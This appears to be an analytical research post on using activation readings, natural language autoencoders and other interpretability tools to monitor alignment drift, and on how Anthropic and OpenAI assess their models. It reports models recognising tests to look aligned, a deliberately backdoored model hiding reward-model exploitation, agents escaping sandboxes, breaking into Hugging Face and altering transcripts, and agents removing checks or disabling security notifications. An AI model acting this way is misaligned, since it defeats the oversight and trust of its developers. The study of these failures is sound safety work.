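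The team kept only those of these vectors whose concepts an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. It then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because their concepts did not distinguish AlphaZero's games from human ones well enough.

Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

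| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each player had only 12 to 16 puzzles per stage, so the smallest gain was one more puzzle, and there was no comparison group that studied something else. The players' comments make the result more convincing than the numbers alone. They understood and admired plans that broke the usual rules of good play, and one described an idea as "not natural". But learning sometimes failed. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about giving up material to gain space, but not in a later puzzle on the same concept.

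The grandmasters learned from examples, not definitions. Schut and colleagues suggest that communicating such knowledge may require new language, but they avoided the need for it by relying on the players' ability to generalise. A developer could try the same with a direction in a language model that is worth monitoring but has no name. They would show people many situations in which the direction is strongly active, until people can predict which new situations will strongly activate it.

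Values would be harder to learn this way than chess. A chess puzzle has a checkable answer, and winning games shows that a program's ideas are good. People studying an unfamiliar value in a model might instead learn a similar, more familiar one, and they would have no game results to check it against. The study also can't show what share of a machine's concepts people could learn, because the team selected the ones that were easy to teach.

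### Do capable models come to share concepts?

The mismatch would matter less if capable models all came to represent the world in much the same way, and that way suited human concepts. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) argues for the first of these conditions. It argues that as neural networks grow, their representations become more alike, even between image models and text models, because they converge on a shared statistical model of reality.

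Gröger, Wen and Brbić found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that part of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Many similarity measures give two unrelated networks a higher score when their activations contain more numbers. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from. To correct for both effects, the team shuffled the items so that the two networks' activations no longer corresponded, and measured the score that arose by chance.

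After this correction, most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared. The overlap between different networks' nearest neighbours for the same item was still significantly higher than chance. For the 10 nearest neighbours among 1,000 other items, chance overlap averages 1%. The distances to neighbours matched much less closely across networks.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agreement between models goes beyond close neighbours. The researchers joined all the items in each model into one network, keeping the total length of the links as short as possible, and found that more capable models share more of these links. When they also required the links' lengths to match, the agreement weakened, and with strict matching it barely increased with capability.

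If capable models group the same things together, a new model is likely to have a concept that corresponds to deception and covers mostly the same examples. But a trait reading is a distance along a direction, and models differ most in these distances. A threshold calibrated on one model therefore can't be trusted on another, as Nghiem and colleagues found with Qwen 14B.

The convergence studies compared models with one another, using images, video and text, but did not test whether the shared categories match what people mean by honesty or power-seeking. Models that converge on an accurate picture of the world could also still have different values, since two models can agree about what a lie is and differ in how readily they lie.

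### Reading activations without choosing a direction

Some methods don't require people to choose the concept in advance. In one, Mallen and colleagues recorded the normal pattern of probe scores across all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the pattern was on new questions. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of 0.95, without any examples of untruthful behaviour. But new work and new skills also look unusual to such a detector, and a more capable model will have plenty of both.

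Other methods look for labels that are consistent with one another according to the model, and can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested one such method on a made-up personal preference for poems that mention the sun. The method did no better than guessing at which of two poems was preferred. These methods could also miss a safety concept that people care about but the model rarely uses.

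Natural language autoencoders go further and describe activations in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them at Anthropic from two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a single activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short explanation of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the explanation and tries to reproduce the activation. The quality of the reconstruction is

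1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always guessing the average activation. Training rewards the verbaliser for explanations that allow a good reconstruction, and trains the reconstructor to make better use of them.

This score does not require readable English, so the team first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had instructed to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. This gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

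The explanations have some causal connection to what the model does. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyming couplet with "rabbit", and the explanation of its activation at the line break mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The rhyme changed accordingly about half the time.

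The method has already helped in audits. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations suggested that it had decided early on that the user was really a Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions but not the answers. A list of monitored traits would have been very unlikely to include this one. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports signs that the model suspected it was being tested, although it never wrote this down. These signs appeared in 16% of cases in an evaluation of destructive coding, compared with less than 1% of real conversations.

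The hardest test was an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. An AI auditor had to find the motive that linked these habits. With the autoencoder, and without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of trials. With other interpretability tools, including sparse autoencoders, it succeeded in less than 3%.

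This is an advance for investigators, who can follow up each finding. But it offers little support for a claim that a model has no hidden motive, because the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. Even if the method never raised a false alarm, a failed search would lower a 10% probability of a hidden motive only to about 9%. The result also depended on the layer, as autoencoders trained on a later layer revealed particular biases but not the motive behind them.

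The verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens for every activation, so Anthropic considers it impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. A developer could still use it on selected activations from two checkpoints. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more direct approach, subtracting the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and putting the difference into words. This recovered the secret word from most of the tested models trained to conceal one. It detected emergent misalignment better than a method that used only the models' outputs, but worse than the best existing methods for comparing models.

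A verbaliser trained on the original model can also work on a changed copy. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on three copies that each concealed a different word. At positions where the text was identical for all three, the unchanged verbaliser named the word that copy was concealing 12% to 25% of the time, so it must have got the word from the activation. However, the copies had been only lightly fine-tuned, and in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* the reconstruction became noticeably worse in the largest model.

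### Can words carry a concept that people lack?

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true explanation. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to pick out an activation while giving a wrong account of what it does. Similarly, the nickname "Lucky" may tell everyone which person you mean, even if the person isn't lucky.

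*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested the difference on one openly released autoencoder, using its reconstructor to pick which of two explanations better fitted an activation. The reconstructor picked the activation's own explanation over one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. It picked that explanation over an edited version with one false claim about the conversation only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons, the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 73%, so this may be no better than chance. The paper treated the original explanations as true, although autoencoders often invent details, and this could have made the result look somewhat worse than it was.

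Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than specific claims, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. These findings concern the text the model was reading, which people can check. Nobody has comparable figures for claims about a model's plans or motives.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) also reports that when a verbaliser knew things the target model did not, it made up answers from its own knowledge. Starting the verbaliser as a copy of the target reduces this difference in knowledge. In drift monitoring, however, a verbaliser copied from the reference checkpoint might lack a concept that the later model has acquired.

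If a model has a useful concept for which English has no word, the verbaliser might explain it at length using familiar concepts, as a chess coach might explain a new idea in terms of space, king safety and active pieces. If the concept were too subtle to explain in a few hundred tokens, the explanation might omit it. The autoencoders fail to reconstruct 20% to 40% of the variation in activations. Much of this may be unimportant, but it could easily include an unfamiliar concept.

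The two parts might also develop a private code, using an odd phrase for the new concept that only the reconstructor can interpret. That would raise the score without helping a human reader. There is little sign of this so far. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, translated them into French and shuffled their points, the reconstructions became only slightly worse. Denamganaï's paraphrases also had little effect. So current explanations mostly work through their ordinary meaning. This makes them readable, but they depend on words that people already understand. Stronger training for reconstruction might produce new vocabulary, though in some early runs that skipped the summaries, the explanations became garbled as the scores rose.

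Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that some information may be "unverbalizable", meaning that the model can't express it in language. For example, a model with a backdoor might be unable to name the trigger even though other methods can detect it in the model's activations. Probes and sparse autoencoders don't depend on a model's ability to describe itself, so they remain useful alongside a verbaliser.

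The Jacobian lens, also from Anthropic, is a simpler way to turn activations into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe it as a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much a slight change in each number in an earlier layer would change each number in a later layer. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text to translate an activation into a list of tokens. An improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations and gives less weight to the groups that produce noise. The lens is a single linear map per layer, so it needs no second model to write an explanation. But its vocabulary is the model's list of tokens, so a concept without a word could appear only as a mixture of related words.

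The chess study suggests a way to test whether any of these methods can communicate a new concept. Researchers could train a model to follow a rule that has no ordinary name, give people only the explanations of its activations, and ask them to predict what the model will do in new situations. If these people predicted no better than others who had seen only the model's outputs, the explanations would have failed to convey the rule, even if the reconstructor could accurately reproduce the activations from them.

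## What weight do developers give internal monitoring today?

Anthropic reads its models' activations when it assesses them, and OpenAI has agreed to let an outside company do so. But neither company appears to have published a safety argument that would fail without such readings. So far the readings have mostly revealed problems or helped to explain bad behaviour people had already seen.

### Anthropic's risk reports

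Anthropic's first attempt at a safety case for misalignment covered Claude Opus 4 and took about six months. Bowman had expected part of it to argue that the model had no intention of committing sabotage, perhaps with evidence from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He was fairly sure current models have no hidden malign aims, but he couldn't rule out that something in a single conversation would shift a model out of its usual persona and cause it to do damage. A trait monitor that averages over neutral prompts wouldn't rule out such a shift either.

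For its pilot sabotage risk report, Anthropic listed nine ways in which the model could start a catastrophe, such as stealing its own weights or tampering with safety research, and defended a few dozen small claims. Many of the questions it had to answer were about the company itself, such as who would notice strange behaviour and how quickly they would respond. According to *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, the report used no interpretability methods, which would mean its conclusion that the risk was very low didn't depend on readings of the model's internals. However, Bowman said the exercise showed how an interpretability method the company had neglected could make part of the case much stronger.

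Anthropic's August 2026 report mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and another model that it calls Model 2. Its claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely is the closest to a claim about values. Anthropic supports it in four ways:

- Experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experience with deliberately adversarial training suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
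- The particular training these models received is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- The alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations of each model, suggests that it is unlikely.

Internal readings would contribute mainly through the alignment assessment. If Anthropic left them out, that assessment would provide weaker support, but the other three sources of support would remain.

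No single support is enough to justify the conclusion, so it depends on combining them, which works only if they don't all fail for the same reason. If the earlier models and the current ones all behaved well because they recognised tests, the first and last supports would fail together. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that test awareness may be more common than it believes. According to a heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the company's method but agreed that the risk is low.

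When Anthropic updated the argument for Mythos 5.2, it accepted that the model's greater capabilities had weakened the support from the alignment assessment. thezvi reports that the company kept its conclusion because it considered the conclusion overdetermined, meaning it had more support than it needed. This is reasonable if the remaining supports are independent, but each new model can reduce that surplus, and nobody has measured how large it was to begin with.

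Help Net Security reports that the evidence for Mythos 5.2 came from monitoring during training, transcript reviews, outside tests and interpretability. One of the clearest results came from a behavioural test in which Anthropic gave the model more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of the tasks, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low.

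The best-known internal finding about Mythos 5.2 is that awareness of being tested often shaped its choices in audits. This finding weakens that case. Without it, the drop from 39% to 3.1% would look more reassuring than it should. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing it, but the "low" rating evidently isn't based on it.

It also matters which checkpoint people examined. According to thezvi, METR tested an early version of the model underlying Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released. Testing a more capable version is a cautious way to look for dangerous abilities. It is less useful for assessing values, because a later version may be less capable and still have worse dispositions. Applying the earlier results on values to the later version requires a further argument or measurement.

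### What the readings added

In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. People could see the actions without access to activations, but the analyses made carelessness a less likely explanation. This matters for judging the model's values, because a model that deletes a file after misunderstanding its instructions needs a different remedy from one that represents the deletion as forbidden and carries on.

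Anthropic had already seen signs of concealment in Mythos Preview's activations, and its assessment of the model also came close to testing how much it means when such checks find nothing. According to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the model's system card, specialists in alignment, interpretability and security had 24 hours to examine Mythos Preview before Anthropic's staff could use it in agentic tools. They ran about 12 lines of assessment in parallel and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but they missed the model's most concerning behaviours, which emerged only later. Many of the assessments were presumably behavioural, so the failure wasn't only one of interpretability, but a day of testing that included internal evidence still turned out to give only weak evidence that the model was safe.

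Opus 4.6's activations showed that its good behaviour in tests was less informative than it looked. In one test, the model learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It refused to blackmail him, gave an ethical reason, and never mentioned that the situation might be a test. Natural language autoencoders, which put activations into words, described the scenario as one built to manipulate the model. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that this method found test awareness in more than 5% of cases in 10 of 16 evaluations, while the model's stated awareness stayed near zero in most of them. The refusal may well have been sincere, but developers can't establish that with a test the model recognises.

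### Claude Sonnet 4.5

In 2025, Anthropic used activations to correct a behavioural test. When the company ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the model had become much better at recognising tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass them.

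Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic then looked for a direction that represented this awareness. They took the difference in activations between prompts like "you're in a test" and prompts like "you are talking to a real user", which is essentially how researchers make a trait direction. Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, calls the method very simple in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. When Lindsey's team subtracted this direction from the model's activations and reran the tests, Sonnet 4.5 now misbehaved roughly 8% of the time.

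The model's true rate of misbehaviour may be higher or lower than 8%. Nanda, Engels and colleagues say that the subtraction only partly solved the problem. If it removed the model's awareness of the test in half of the runs, and the model behaved perfectly in the other half, the rate without awareness would be 16%. The true rate could also be lower than 8%, because changing a model's activations may disrupt its judgement or its refusals as well as its awareness of a test. Researchers can check for this by subtracting unrelated directions of the same size. If those also cause misbehaviour, some of the 8% comes from the disturbance.

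Whatever the exact rate, the experiment showed that the original 0% was not good evidence of alignment. The direction only had to weaken the model's awareness enough to change its behaviour, so an imperfect direction was sufficient. If the rate had stayed at 0%, the result would have been much harder to interpret, because the model might have been well behaved or the subtraction might have failed to remove its awareness.

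A reference checkpoint must have behaved well for reasons other than recognising a test. The case also shows that a developer could check this by suppressing the model's awareness of being tested and repeating the examination, which is practical at least while people can still judge the model's work. The method can't replace that judgement, because a person or another model had to recognise the misaligned answers that made up the 8%. If Sonnet 4.5 had been writing code too complicated to grade, suppressing the awareness might have made it start planting flaws without anyone noticing.

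Test awareness doesn't always make a model look better than it is. In a December 2026 post about measuring alignment, OpenAI reports that models which often reason about how they are being evaluated respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. The result somewhat surprised the company, and its experiments suggest that it depends partly on what a model thinks the test is for. For instance, a model might ignore a warning because it assumes that getting past the warning is the task. The models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing them. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that suppressing test awareness will always uncover worse behaviour, or adjust every test result downwards by a fixed amount.

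### Monitors in production

By December 2026, Anthropic was using internal readings for more than assessing new models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that tools for translating activations into text now form the basis of monitors the company runs in production, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Lindsey's is the clearest statement from a developer of how much weight such readings can be given. A monitor that isn't a primary defence can still be worth running for its alarms, but a safety case that relied on the absence of alarms would give the monitor more weight than Lindsey does.

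His team used to aim for a full understanding of how neural networks work, but now favours research that could improve safety within about 18 months. This is partly because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude and other models have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

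The two main applications Lindsey describes are catching misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Both start from particular acts, whereas trait monitoring measures whether a model's general tendencies have moved since an accepted checkpoint. The team also wants to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment, which is closer to trait monitoring.

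### OpenAI's behavioural measurements

OpenAI's December post describes three ways of measuring alignment, and all of them examine what models do.

The first is a fixed set of tests for known failures, such as getting round restrictions or misleading users about why a task failed. OpenAI repeats these tests across generations of models, which makes them a behavioural form of drift monitoring. However, a newer model may recognise a test environment as artificial when its predecessor did not, so a change in the score may reflect better recognition of the test rather than a change in values.

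The second is observation during training and real use. OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag misaligned behaviour during reinforcement learning, and uses these flags to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. In one case from internal use, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security notifications because it took the instruction to cover them. The company admits that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that changes in users and tasks make models hard to compare.

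To make comparisons fairer, OpenAI also gives different models the same real conversations, with identifying details removed, and has each model continue from the same point. For tasks that involve tools, another language model simulates the tools' responses. A developer could record activations on these conversations, which are much closer to real work than a monitor's usual questions about music or cryptocurrency. But inconsistent tool responses can reveal to the model that it is in a simulation.

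The third approach uses AI auditors that search for misbehaviour, changing the task and environment as they learn how the model reacts. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost data. OpenAI plans to make this kind of auditing a core source of evidence for its safety cases.

Each of the three approaches depends on someone or something recognising bad behaviour. None of them uses activations, although OpenAI named activation monitoring as a possible alternative when it released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also acknowledges that evidence which justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

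Evidence from activations was also missing from the reports on OpenAI's most serious known incident, according to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026). In July 2026, AI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. METR found that the agents had made small alterations to roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it couldn't rule out that it had missed better forgeries. By Henry's count, the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" never appear in METR's 91-page report.

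The investigators had little choice, because neither METR nor OpenAI's own researchers could run the main model involved. Henry also accepts that current tools are poorly suited to long episodes with many agents. Developers don't have to store every activation to make such an investigation possible, because running a saved, unaltered transcript through the saved checkpoint reproduces the activations. The no-drift argument requires developers to keep old checkpoints anyway.

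OpenAI says its current monitoring of written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in. If so, the most urgent lesson from the incident is to run the monitors that already exist.

### Outside assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations that allow them to work inside the company. thezvi quotes the terms from OpenAI's announcement and from the assessors.

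| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish some findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Can sample relevant checkpoints; the scope of a second assessment is not settled |
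| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about internal-only models |

Goodfire's project is the closest to trait monitoring, because its researchers will examine activations during training. OpenAI says its staff will use the findings to improve safety. This may be very useful, but if Goodfire's tools later detected no problems, the result would not be independent evidence of safety, because OpenAI would have used those tools' findings to change the model. It could be independent if Goodfire withheld some of its probes from OpenAI until the training run ended.

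thezvi thinks that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise.

Apollo's assessment could contribute more directly to a safety case about drift. One of the four claims it will examine is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers. A drift case needs such evidence to set the prior probability of drift. Apollo will have access to training data, selected checkpoints and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

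Critics consider the access too narrow. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would have the same access as employees. thezvi points out that these assessors can't read the company's Slack messages, can speak only to certain people, and won't check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired argue that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. For internal monitoring, the most important access is to checkpoints and the training record, and the agreements grant some of that access.

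### Nanda's turn to practical uses

Neel Nanda helped found the branch of interpretability that tries to work out a network's mechanisms in detail. Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, reports that Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of this project is probably dead. He no longer sees a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. If he is right, developers can't expect to inspect a model completely and rule out deception.

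Nanda's team at Google DeepMind changed direction partly for practical reasons. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it judged by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a few features. These scores improved, but the team couldn't say what a better score was good for, and the method had mixed results on specific tasks. The researchers had predicted that classifiers built from a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Nanda now says that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but worse than linear probes and steering when researchers already know which concept they want.

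This supports using simple directions in trait monitors, where people choose the concepts beforehand, and using other tools to look for unexpected drift. Nanda also wants researchers to test their methods on "proxy tasks", measurable problems that resemble the one they ultimately care about. For a trait monitor, a suitable task would be to find the drifted models in a blind test, which would be much more informative than a high score for separating two sets of prompts.

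Nanda's favourite example of the practical approach is the work on Sonnet 4.5. He finds it striking that subtracting the model's activations on one kind of prompt from those on another worked, when years of trying to understand models fully had produced nothing usable. But a crude tool was enough because the researchers wanted to expose a problem. Proving that no problem exists requires much more, and Nanda doesn't claim that his approach can do it. He describes interpretability as one part of a portfolio and "not a silver bullet".

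Some researchers think the change gives up too much. One commenter on the DeepMind team's post complained that large parts of the field no longer aspire to solve misalignment, and argued that a focus on near-term impact steers people away from fundamental discoveries. Another replied that most progress comes from marginal improvements. The disagreement matters for safety cases because marginal improvements, such as better probes, could lower a monitor's miss rate on known kinds of drift within a year or two, but only a much deeper theory could explain why no other kind is possible. Nobody can say when, or whether, such a theory will arrive.

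### Amodei's test of alignment

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for the more ambitious hope in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wanted something like a brain scan for AI models that would probably reveal tendencies such as lying or seeking power. He compared interpretability to a test set in machine learning, the examples that developers hold back from training to get an unbiased measure of what a system has learned. Other techniques would train the model to be aligned, and interpretability would check independently whether they had worked. He set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

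The comparison explains well why developers should keep monitors out of training, because a test set loses its value once a system has trained on it. Anthropic's tools have improved a lot since then. But Lindsey said less than a month before 2027 that they can't yet be a primary line of defence, so the company seems likely to miss the goal, at least if "reliably" means well enough to depend on.

Amodei's more recent proposals focus more on procedure. In a November 2026 essay, he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company now assesses the effects of significant algorithmic advances on safety and monitorability before using them in training. This could help trait monitoring considerably, because a training method that scrambles the model's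 trait directions or hides more of its reasoning is easier to reject beforehand than to correct for afterwards.

Amodei also proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators with employee-like access, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the pace of development. None depends on a breakthrough in interpretability. He may still hold his earlier hope, because a law has to work with the methods that exist.

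Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that he doesn't explain how the company would find out. The brain scan was supposed to fill this gap in the proposals. Behavioural tests could reveal the problem while people can still judge what the models do. For models whose work nobody can grade, Anthropic would need a test of their internals that it trusts enough to act on, even when their behaviour looks fine and stopping would be expensive.
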